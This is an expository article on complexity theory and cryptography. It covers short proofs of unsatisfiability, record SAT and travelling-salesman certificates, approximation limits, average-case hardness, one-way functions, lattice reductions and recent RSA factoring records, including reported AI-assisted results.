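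If some proof method gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time, those proofs are certificates of unsatisfiability, so unsatisfiability is in NP. Every other problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, so NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates by definition, and the program that checks them is such a proof method. Showing that every proof method needs long proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can certify its no answers as easily as its yes answers, so P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

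### An optimal tour through 85,900 cities

Even if NP ≠ coNP, particular instances can have manageable certificates. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found an optimal tour through 49 US cities and gave a proof short enough to check by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a certificate for the largest instance in a standard collection of test problems. The number of possible tours through those cities has more than 386,000 digits.

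The tour has length 142,382,641. The rest of the certificate proves that no tour is shorter, in two stages:

1. It lists 18,312 inequalities that every tour satisfies, including thousands based on moats and more complicated shapes. Their multipliers prove that every tour is at least 142,381,678.19 long, which falls 963 short of the tour's length.
2. It closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. Every tour crosses the boundary around a set of cities an even number of times, so one case covers two crossings and another covers four or more. The splitting continues until the multipliers in each case prove a bound above 142,382,640. Since lengths are whole numbers, no tour can beat 142,382,641.

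The original solution took more than 136 CPU years (one CPU year is one processor running for a year). Checking the certificate took 568.9 hours, about 1/2,100 as long, although the two computations did not use identical machines. The checker compared the bounds for all the cases in 69.9 seconds. It spent nearly all of its time confirming 826 unusual inequalities, each by solving a smaller travelling salesman problem.

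The check doesn't depend on the accuracy of the software that found the multipliers. Linear programming software usually rounds numbers, so its multipliers can be slightly wrong. The checker uses exact arithmetic to adjust them until they prove a valid bound, which may be slightly weaker.

### When checking takes longer than solving

A Pythagorean triple consists of whole numbers a, b and c with a^2 + b^2 = c^2, such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups with no triple inside either group, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A computer can check such a division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the proof that none exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

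They also found why 7,825 fits in neither group. Every suitable division of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group. This explanation does not replace the long proof, because one must still prove that every suitable division places these four numbers this way.

Schur's problem is similar. The goal is to find how far we can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with k colours before some a, b and a + b must have the same colour (a and b may be equal). With two colours, suppose 1 is red. Then 2 has to be blue, 4 has to be red, and 3 has to be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5, so the answer is 4. For three colours the answer is 13. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that for five colours it is 160. A program can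 find a valid colouring of the first 160 numbers in under a minute, but the proof that 161 is impossible fills more than 2,000 terabytes.

| Claim | Solving (CPU years) | Checking (CPU years) | Size of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour through 85,900 cities | 136 | 0.065 | 32 megabytes |
| Pythagorean triples, original check | 4.0 | 1.8 | almost 200 terabytes |
| Pythagorean triples, later check | 1.4 (to recreate the proof) | 9.5 | 389 terabytes |
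| Schur number five | 14 | 36 | over 2,000 terabytes |

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes the later check of the Pythagorean proof, which used a checker that had itself been proved correct by computer. Converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871 CPU days, and checking it took 2,608. For Schur number five, producing the detailed proof took 20.5 of the 36 years, and checking it took 15.6. In both cases, checking was slower than solving, contrary to what the usual claim suggests.

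The evidence is still useful because it removes the need to trust the program that found it. A solver is large, heavily optimised software, and one mistake could make it miss a solution. The checker for Schur number five is much simpler, and a theorem prover has confirmed that it accepts only valid proofs. The check may be worth 36 more CPU years to someone who wants a reliable answer, but it doesn't save any computing time.

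The tour's certificate is probably so much smaller because one set of multipliers can rule out an enormous number of tours at once, while the other two proofs go through millions of cases. Heule and his co-authors split the Pythagorean problem into a million cases, and the solver refuted each one separately. The proof also has to show that the cases cover every possibility, since a missing case could contain a solution.

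### Certificates from current solvers

SAT solvers, which are programs that decide satisfiability, commonly write their refutations in a format called DRAT. Each line adds a clause. To check most lines, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and follows the values this forces until it reaches a contradiction. For G, four lines are enough: "x1 or x2", "x1", "x2" and the empty clause. To check "x1 or x2", the checker sets both variables to false. One clause of G then forces x3 to be true and another forces it to be false. DRAT also permits steps that introduce new variables, and Heule and colleagues note that this makes it as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial difference in proof length. The pigeonhole formulas therefore have short DRAT proofs, although a solver still has to find them.

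The annual SAT Competition has for years required main-track solvers to supply a proof when they claim a formula is unsatisfiable. Integer programming solvers have been slower to adopt certificates, partly because most calculate with rounded numbers. Version 10 of the academic solver SCIP, released in late 2025, added a mode that uses exact fractions and can write a certificate.

*PBLean* (2026) connects another kind of solver to Lean, the proof language that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their recent claims. It accepts proofs written in terms of inequalities between variables that are 0 or 1, which suit counting arguments better than clauses do. One application is to the Paley graph for a prime p. Its points are the numbers from 0 to p − 1, and a line joins two points if their difference leaves the same remainder on division by p as some square. The largest set of points with no lines between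 them has 6 points for p = 97 and 5 for p = 101. Each result combines an explicit set of that size with a proof that no larger set exists, matching the definition of DP. Checking the graph for 101 took 200 seconds. The same checker used a 209-line proof to confirm that three colours are not enough for Schur's problem up to 14.

A verified checker only establishes that a particular formula has no solution. People still have to check that the formula expresses the intended question, and *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out that nobody can formally guarantee that it does. The practical precaution is to keep the program that translates the question into a formula short enough for people to read. The program for the Pythagorean formula has 19 lines, and the one for Schur number five has about a dozen.

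### Settling for close to the best

A bound can show that an answer is close to optimal even when nobody can prove that it is optimal. For the bakery, the multipliers (3, 0, 0) prove only that 3x + 3y ≤ 12. Since y cannot be negative, no plan earns more than 12, so the plan that earns 11 is within 1 of the best. The first stage of the 85,900-city proof was enough to show that the tour was at most 963 units, or about 0.0007 per cent, longer than the shortest possible tour.

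Some algorithms come with such a guarantee for every instance. Suppose that going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. The shortest network of roads that connects all the cities is easy to find. It is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one road from a tour leaves a network that connects every city. Driving along each road of the network once in each direction visits every city, and skipping cities already visited turns the drive into a tour. This tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one. In 1976 Nicos Christofides reduced the factor from 2 to 1.5, as did Anatoliy Serdyukov independently. An improvement in 2020 lowered it only very slightly.

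If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tour within a fixed factor of the shortest unless P = NP. It is NP-complete to decide whether a graph with n points has a round trip along its lines that visits every point once. Given such a graph, we set the distance between two points to 1 if a line joins them and to 100n if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, and otherwise every tour is longer than 100n. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 could tell these cases apart, and would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any other fixed factor.

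For 3-SAT, the corresponding aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment fails to satisfy any given clause with probability 1/8, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses. Some assignment must do at least as well as this average, and we can find one by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that leaves the higher average. For 430 clauses, this method guarantees at least 377. For G, it guarantees seven of the eight clauses, which is the maximum.

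The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, limits such guarantees unless P = NP. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs", which can be checked by reading a few randomly chosen places.) One form of the theorem gives a polynomial-time translation of any problem in NP into 3-SAT with a gap. If the answer is yes, some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and if the answer is no, every assignment leaves at least a fixed fraction of them unsatisfied. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came closer to the maximum than that fraction could tell the two cases apart, so P would equal NP.

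In 1997 Johan Håstad found the exact limit for clauses with three different variables. For every constant e above 0, he gave a translation that turns yes instances into satisfiable formulas and no instances into formulas in which at most 7/8 + e of the clauses can be satisfied at once. Unless P = NP, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than the 7/8 that a random assignment satisfies on average, even when the formula is satisfiable.

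The same translation limits what short proofs can establish about an answer. Suppose every formula with at most 7/8 + e of its clauses satisfiable had a short proof that its clauses cannot all be satisfied. We could then translate any unsatisfiable formula into one of these and use the short proof to certify that the original is unsatisfiable, so NP would equal coNP. If NP and coNP differ, some formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable, even though no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + e of their clauses.

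How close a guarantee can come to the optimum varies widely between problems:

| Problem | Known guarantee in polynomial time | Limit unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour, arbitrary distances | no fixed factor | no fixed factor |
| Shortest tour, direct routes never longer than detours | slightly under 1.5 times the shortest | no factor below 123/122 |
| Shortest tour, straight-line distances on a map | any fixed factor above 1 | no exact solution |
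| Most clauses satisfied, three different variables in each | 7/8 of the maximum | no fixed share above 7/8 |
| Largest clique among n points | within a factor slightly below n | no factor of n^(1−e), for any constant e above 0 |

These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every instance, and a bound for one instance can be much tighter. Christofides's guarantee alone ensures only that a tour through the 85,900 cities is at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, while the multipliers for that instance showed that the tour found was at most 0.0007 per cent longer.

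## Hardness on typical instances and one-way functions

NP-completeness likewise describes a problem as a whole. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, but these may be so rare that nobody encounters one. One example is a problem whose inputs are strings of 2m bits. If the first m bits are all zero, we read the other m as a 3-SAT formula and ask whether it is satisfiable. Otherwise the answer is no. This problem is NP-complete, because any m-bit 3-SAT formula becomes an instance of it when we put m zeros in front. But a random string of 2,000 bits starts with 1,000 zeros with probability 2^−1000, so a program that always answers no is almost never wrong on such strings.

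A problem's NP-hardness doesn't imply that a given instance is hard, though people often assume it does. For example, we can know that timetabling is NP-hard without knowing whether next term's timetable will be hard to produce. A single instance can't be hard in the technical sense, because some program simply prints its answer. To say that typical instances are hard, we first have to specify how the instances are generated.

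### Random formulas and industrial formulas

To make a random 3-SAT formula, we draw each clause by choosing three different variables and negating each with probability 1/2. Whether the formula is satisfiable depends mostly on the number of clauses per variable. Almost all large formulas are satisfiable when this ratio is below about 4.27, and almost none are when it is above. This figure comes from experiments and methods of statistical physics. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, cite a proof by Ding, Sly and Sun that such a sharp threshold exists when clauses are long enough. Nobody has proved the value for 3-SAT.

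A cruder limit is easy to prove. Each assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. For 100 variables and 600 clauses the average is about 1/49,000, so at most about one such formula in 49,000 has a solution. For 430 clauses the average is about 147,000, but only about half of the formulas have any solution. Some have very many, which raises the average.

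In experiments, random formulas take longest to solve near the threshold. Formulas with fewer clauses have many solutions, and in formulas with more clauses, contradictions appear sooner. At ratios near 4.27, proving that a formula has no solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 variables. Finding a solution can be much easier. Survey propagation, a method from physics, finds solutions to formulas with a million variables at ratios around 4.2.

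Formulas that come from checking chips and software can also have millions of variables, and solvers finish many of them, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable. A million variables have 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, a number with 301,030 digits. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams said of satisfiability, "It's solved all the time in practice." Industrial formulas have a structure that random ones lack. Fixing a few variables often forces most of the others, and a clause that the solver learns from one failure can rule out a huge number of assignments. Nobody can fully explain why solvers do so well on these formulas, and Vyas and Williams warn that future applications may produce very different instances. The best available way to judge how hard a kind of instance is in practice is to run a good solver on examples of it and see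 how the running time grows with their size.

Even random formulas near the threshold may be easier than the worst ones. The PPZ algorithm, named after Paturi, Pudlák and Zane, goes through the variables in random order. If a clause has no true part yet and only one undecided part, the algorithm makes that part true. Otherwise it tosses a coin for the next variable, so each variable that the clauses force saves a toss. If the finished assignment fails, the algorithm starts again. On F, the formula with three variables and six clauses, the clauses always force the last variable, so each attempt succeeds half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a purely random guess.

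Vyas and Williams proved that random formulas force more variables than worst-case formulas do. If every clause has k literals, PPZ finds a solution to a satisfiable random formula, with high probability, in time 2^(n(1 − c log k/k)), but it needs about 2^(n(1 − c′/k)) on specially constructed formulas, where c and c′ are constants. If both constants were 1 and k were 64, the exponents would be 0.906n and 0.984n. Random formulas are therefore easier for PPZ, but both running times are exponential.

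### What "hard on average" means

Average-case complexity, which Levin founded in the 1980s, studies a problem together with a distribution of instances. A fast program must be able to sample from this distribution. Otherwise, we could put all the weight on the worst instances, even if nobody could produce them. The problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on more than a small share of the instances.

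Some definitions of average-case easiness let an algorithm give wrong answers on a small share of instances, while others let it say "don't know" on a small share but never give a wrong answer. For random 3-SAT with six clauses per variable, a program that always outputs "unsatisfiable" does very well by the first standard but fails the second, because it is wrong about the rare satisfiable formulas. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can accept every satisfiable formula and still refute at least half of the random formulas above the threshold. If he was right, there is no efficient way to prove that a typical one of these random formulas has no solution, even though almost all of them have none.

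### One-way functions

A function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but for every efficient algorithm A,

Pr[A(f(x)) is a preimage of f(x)] is negligible,

where x is a random string of n bits. A preimage of f(x) is any x′ with f(x′) = f(x), so A does not have to recover the original x. An efficient algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and may toss coins. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. So 2^−n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. The claimed refutations of ETH do not contradict this definition, which only rules out attackers that run in polynomial time.

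The best-known candidate for a one-way function multiplies two random primes of equal length. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), nobody has proved that any function now in use is one-way, and secure cryptography is impossible without one-way functions.

A one-way function provides a way to sample a hard instance together with its solution, which neither NP-hardness nor average-case hardness does. Someone draws x, computes y = f(x), and publishes y as a puzzle whose solution they already have. To check anyone else's answer x′, they compute f(x′) and compare it with y. A computer can use this method to recognise a password without storing the password itself.

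Planted 3-SAT formulas, which are built around a hidden assignment chosen first, also come with a solution, but some are easy to solve. A clause's three variables can be negated in eight ways, and the hidden assignment satisfies seven of them. A given variable's literal (the variable or its negation) is true in four of these seven and false in three. With 100 variables and 43,000 clauses, each variable appears about 1,290 times, and its literal is true about 737 times and false about 553 times. Setting each variable to the value that makes most of its literals true therefore almost certainly recovers the whole assignment. With 430 clauses, each variable appears only about 13 times, and this method gets about three in ten variables wrong. Planting also changes the distribution, making a formula with twice as many solutions twice as likely to come up, a fact Vyas and Williams use in *On Super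 Strong ETH*.

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Deciding whether y has a preimage that starts with given bits is an NP problem, so if P = NP, we could quickly find a preimage one bit at a time, just as we found a satisfying assignment for F.

No one knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether hard instances are common, or whether anyone can produce them along with their solutions.

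### From weak to strong one-way functions

Suppose every efficient algorithm fails to invert f on at least 1 per cent of inputs. The function is then only weakly one-way, since an attacker might still succeed 99 times in 100. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed how to strengthen such a function by applying it to many independent inputs:

g(x1, …, xt) = (f(x1), …, f(xt)).

An attacker who works on each place separately inverts all t of them with probability at most 0.99^t. This is about 1 in 23,000 for t = 1,000 and 1 in 540 million for t = 2,000.

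But an attacker might exploit all the places together, so the proof has to cover any attacker B. Let t = 2,000 and suppose that B inverts g with probability one in a million. We can use B to invert f on a given y = f(x):

1. We put y in one of the 2,000 places and fill the rest by applying f to random inputs of our own.
2. We run B. If it succeeds, its output contains a preimage of y.
3. If it fails, we try again with fresh inputs, many times for each place.

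We call x stubborn if, wherever we put f(x), B succeeds with probability below 2.5 × 10^−10. Inputs to g that contain a stubborn string contribute at most 2,000 × 2.5 × 10^−10 = 5 × 10^−7 to B's success probability, which is half of the total. The other half must come from inputs without stubborn strings, so if s is the share of strings that are stubborn, (1 − s)^2000 is at least 5 × 10^−7 and s is at most 0.73 per cent. For any other x, the probability that 2.8 × 10^10 runs with y in the right place all fail is below 0.1 per cent. Our method therefore fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs, which contradicts the assumption about f.

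The method may need 5.6 × 10^13 runs of B. The theorem still holds, because this number is polynomial in t and in one over B's success rate, but with so large a number the proof guarantees little about the security of g at a particular size.

### Levin's universal function

Levin found a single function that, once strengthened, is one-way if any one-way function exists. Its input is a program M followed by a string x. The function runs M on x for at most n^2 steps, where n is the input length, and outputs M and the result. If any one-way function exists, there is also one that runs within this time limit, because adding unused bits to the input reduces the running time relative to the input length.

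Suppose a one-way function exists and its program has 100 bits. A random input to Levin's function begins with that program with probability 2^−100, about 8 × 10^−31, and the output is then hard to invert. This probability does not shrink as inputs get longer, so Levin's function is weakly one-way. Yao's method would need more than 10^30 copies of it to make it strongly one-way. The function is useless in practice, but it gives cryptographers an explicit candidate that is secure for large enough inputs if any one-way function exists.

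### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that fit what theorists could prove. He imagined a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by giving him a problem that he can't solve but that the teacher can show the answer to.

| World | What is true there | What checking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | little, if the fast algorithms are practical, since people can find answers themselves |
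| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but typical instances from every samplable distribution are easy | a lot on rare instances, little on the rest |
| Pessiland | some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | a lot if somebody supplies an answer, but nobody can make hard puzzles with known answers |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | a lot, and people can make hard puzzles with known answers |
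| Cryptomania | public-key encryption exists | as in Minicrypt, and strangers can agree on a secret in public |

In Heuristica, the teacher would need about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss would need to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but he can't produce the answer either. In Minicrypt, he can set a hard problem and know its answer. In Cryptomania, he and another pupil can agree on a problem while Gauss listens, and both will know the answer when Gauss does not.

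Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has ruled out any of the other worlds. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that would be a consolation in Pessiland. Under assumptions like those of Pessiland, an efficient algorithm can learn to predict any sequence that a time-bounded process generates. The proof relies on the absence of one-way functions.

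### Ajtai's reduction for lattices

A worst-case to average-case reduction shows that if the worst instances of one problem are hard, then random instances of another are hard too. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found such a reduction for lattice problems. A lattice is the set of points we can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of given vectors. In two dimensions it looks like the crossing points of a slanted grid. Finding short vectors in a lattice seems to be hard in hundreds of dimensions.

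An instance of Ajtai's average-case problem consists of m random columns, each with n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. The task is to give each column a weight of −1, 0 or 1, not all zero, so that the weighted sum in every row is a multiple of q. If q = 11 and the only row is 4, 10, 3, the weights 1, 1 and −1 work because 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

Ajtai proved that an algorithm that solves a noticeable share of these random instances would find fairly short vectors in every n-dimensional lattice. In outline, the reduction works as follows:

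1. Start with n independent lattice vectors of length at most L and use them as the edges of a slanted box. Cut each edge into q equal parts, which divides the box into q^n cells.
2. Draw m random lattice points and shift each into the box by whole edges. Write down the address of its cell, a column of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. If the box is large compared with the lattice's spacing, these addresses are almost perfectly random.
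3. Ask the algorithm for weights that solve the instance formed by the m columns.
4. Add up the lattice points with these weights, and subtract the sum of their cells' corners with the same weights.

The sum of the corners is a whole number of edges in each direction, so both it and the result of step 4 are lattice vectors. Each point is at most nL/q from the corner of its cell, so m points differ from their corners by at most mnL/q in total. If q is at least 2mn, the result therefore has length at most L/2. It can be zero, but this does not happen too often if the points are drawn in a suitable way. After enough repetitions we have a smaller box and can start again, until the box is too small for the addresses to look random.

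An attacker who could solve random instances could therefore find fairly short vectors even in the worst lattices. If finding such vectors is hard in the worst case, Ajtai's problem also gives a one-way function. But this doesn't base cryptography on NP-hardness. The reduction only produces vectors whose length is within a factor of some power of n of the shortest. For approximations this loose, the corresponding yes-or-no problem has short certificates for both answers, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

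### Anthropic's claims about structured lattices

Many practical systems use module lattices, whose vectors have a repeating algebraic structure that saves space and time. Similar reductions exist for them, but these start from the worst module lattices rather than the worst lattices overall. They therefore guarantee nothing if the structure makes even the worst module lattices easy.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that attacks this assumption. According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the claimed running time for certain module-lattice problems is n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack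 on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG considers the lack of better attacks, together with other findings in the release that strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a Lean version of the main claims. CIRG calls its assessment a first one, and as far as is publicly known, nobody had completed an independent check of the proofs by 1 December. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, called the result a claim and expected cryptographers to need weeks or months to work out its consequences for the standards. If the result holds, the worst-case guarantee for these structured lattices becomes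 much weaker against quantum computers as n grows, but Ajtai's original guarantee is unchanged.

### Why NP-complete problems resist this method

Theorists would like a similar reduction that starts from an NP-complete problem. In 2003 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that the most natural kind probably does not exist. Their result covers reductions that fix all their questions before receiving any answers, and whose questions are random instances of a problem in NP. If such a reduction started from 3-SAT, the polynomial hierarchy (PH) would collapse. PH extends NP with questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning move?" A collapse would mean that every question in PH could be expressed with only a few alternations, which most theorists doubt.

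In a simplified version of the argument, the reduction would give unsatisfiable formulas short certificates. Suppose we know that 30 per cent of the reduction's random questions have the answer yes. We generate 10,000 of them and ask someone to supply a certificate for each yes. They can't certify a false yes, so their only way to cheat is to withhold certificates. About 3,000 should arrive, give or take a hundred, so we would notice if they withheld 500. If they withhold only a few, most answers are still right, and the reduction already has to tolerate some wrong ones. We can then run the reduction on their answers and confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable.

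The checker must be given the 30 per cent figure as extra information, which is why the theorem concludes that the hierarchy collapses rather than that NP = coNP. The barrier does not cover reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or proofs that use the average-case algorithm's code as well as its answers.

### One-way functions and short descriptions

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if one natural problem is hard. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, but most strings do not. Fewer than 2^(n−9) programs have at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

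*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states that for a polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + e)n, where e is a positive constant, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm is wrong on a random n-bit string with probability at least 1/p(n), for all sufficiently large n.

To get a one-way function from this hardness, let f(w, M) be w together with the output of the w-bit program M after at most t(n) steps. An algorithm that inverts f can compute K^t(x) by searching for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on. If the inverter rarely fails on f's outputs, it also rarely fails on random strings. This is because every n-bit string x has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, since a program can contain the string itself. If we choose w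 at random up to n + c and then M at random, f therefore outputs x with the length of its shortest program with probability at least 2^−(n+c)/(n + c). A uniform draw produces x with probability 2^−n, which is at most 2^c(n + c) times as large, so the chance of failure grows by at most that factor. Thus if K^t is mildly hard, f is at least weakly one-way, and Yao's method turns it into a strongly one-way function.

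In the other direction, a one-way function can stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. *The program is still there* (2026) uses this to construct strings whose short programs are hard to find. A 1,000-bit seed gives a million-bit string with a fast program of about 1,000 bits. As the sizes grow in this proportion, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a program half as long as the string. Yet if P = NP, a search that fixes one bit at a time would find the shortest fast program quickly. Extending the result from these strings to random ones is the harder half of Liu and Pass's proof.

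### Attempts to exclude Heuristica

It is still open whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP. A proof for NP would also give one for PH, so theorists have concentrated on PH first. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in PH is easy on average, then algorithms can solve all of them in the worst case in time 2^(O(n/log n)). If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for inputs of about a million bits would fall from about a million to about 52,000. Ruling out the PH version of Heuristica would require lowering the worst-case bound to polynomial time.

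In an October 2026 preprint, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues translate this question into one about short programs. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits and we want to know whether some program of a given length prints it within a million steps. An algorithm for the "standard gap" only has to distinguish strings that have such a program from strings that no program of about that length can print even with far more time, perhaps 10^12 steps. For the "mild gap", the larger limit may be only two million steps. In both versions, the programs can consult an oracle for problems in PH.

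The preprint proves that PH is easy on average exactly when the standard gap is easy, and easy in the worst case exactly when the mild gap is easy. Excluding the PH version of Heuristica therefore means showing that a fast algorithm for the standard gap would give one for the mild gap. Goldberg and colleagues can remove the gap when algorithms only have to succeed on average. For the worst case, they construct an oracle relative to which the standard gap is easy and the mild gap is hard, so a proof would have to use non-relativizing techniques.

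Quantum computers may allow a further world, in which hard puzzles exist without one-way functions. An efficient quantum program can produce a one-way puzzle together with its solution, but no efficient quantum algorithm can solve the puzzle. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need*, a September 2026 preprint, claims that such puzzles exist exactly when a quantum version of K^t is hard to measure on average. Relative to suitable oracles, related quantum cryptography remains possible even if P = NP. However, the definition of a one-way puzzle does not require answers to be quick to check, so even the puzzle's maker may have no efficient way to tell whether someone else's answer is right.

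## How cryptographic hardness has held up under attack

Since nobody has proved that any function in practical use is one-way (easy to compute but hard to invert), cryptographers treat hardness as an empirical claim. They publish a problem, invite attacks and choose key lengths based on the best known attack. Factoring has become easier gradually, so they have had time to move to longer keys, but the assumption behind a system called SIKE failed within days.

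### An RSA signature

In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures. The owner of a key multiplies two primes and publishes the product N and an exponent e. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so N = 55, and e = 3. A signature on a message m (a number below 55) is a number s such that s^3 leaves remainder m when divided by 55. For m = 2, the signature is 18, because 18^3 = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2.

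Anyone can check this with two multiplications and a division. The owner finds the signature by computing 2^7 = 128, which leaves remainder 18 on division by 55. The exponent 7 reverses the cubing because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by both 5 − 1 and 11 − 1, so finding it requires the two primes. A forger who knows only 55 and 3 can factor 55 or try every s. Neither is practical for RSA-2048, a common key size, where N has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits.

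Factoring N and forging a signature are both search problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no published algorithm for ordinary computers solves either in polynomial time. Anyone who can factor N can forge signatures, but nobody has proved that forging is as hard as factoring.

### How factoring programs work

To factor a number N, modern methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 1,649, the square of 41 leaves remainder 32 and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400 = 80^2. Since 41 × 43 leaves remainder 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder. So 1,649 divides (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

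The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large RSA numbers, obtains its squares in a more elaborate way. A first stage, sieving, collects billions of relations between numbers that have only small prime factors. A second stage solves a huge system of equations to find a combination of relations that gives squares. The number of steps is roughly

e^(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

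which grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much more slowly than an exponential.

### Factoring records from 2020 to 2026

| Number | Decimal digits | Bits | Factored | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | about 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | up to 2,048 GPUs for about ten days |

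All three come from a set of public challenges that began in 1991. The RSA-250 computation ran on tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Sieving took 2,450 of its 2,700 core-years, as Schneier (2020) notes in *RSA-250 Factored*.

Some reports confuse the two numbers factored in September 2026. John D. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that the number in a challenge's name can count either decimal digits or bits. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, and Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with help from Claude. Weis (2026) gives the number and both prime factors in *RSA-896*. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, so their product ends in 269391, as RSA-896 does. Checking the full product by long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer can do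 almost instantly.

Neither result used a new algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Cognition's coding agents helped Lu adapt existing software to graphics chips and tune it. Lu estimated that this made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice, and that the whole computation cost about $414,000. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports Weis's view that the work does not affect RSA-2048.

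By the formula above, RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Scaling up Lu's costs in the same way gives about $4 × 10^16, a few hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. The extrapolation is rough, and it assumes that nobody finds a better algorithm, a possibility that factoring records cannot rule out.

On 25 November 2026, Google Research published AI-generated papers on factoring. According to ilsoftware.it, one claims to prove, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that a randomised algorithm can factor within a certain time and never give a wrong answer. The algorithm can easily avoid wrong answers by multiplying its factors and trying again if they don't give the original number. The time bound still grows faster than any polynomial, and the method is no faster than existing ones. A rumour also spread that month that an AI company had found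 a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but no company has announced one. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* reports that Scott Aaronson later struck out the blog comment that started the rumour.

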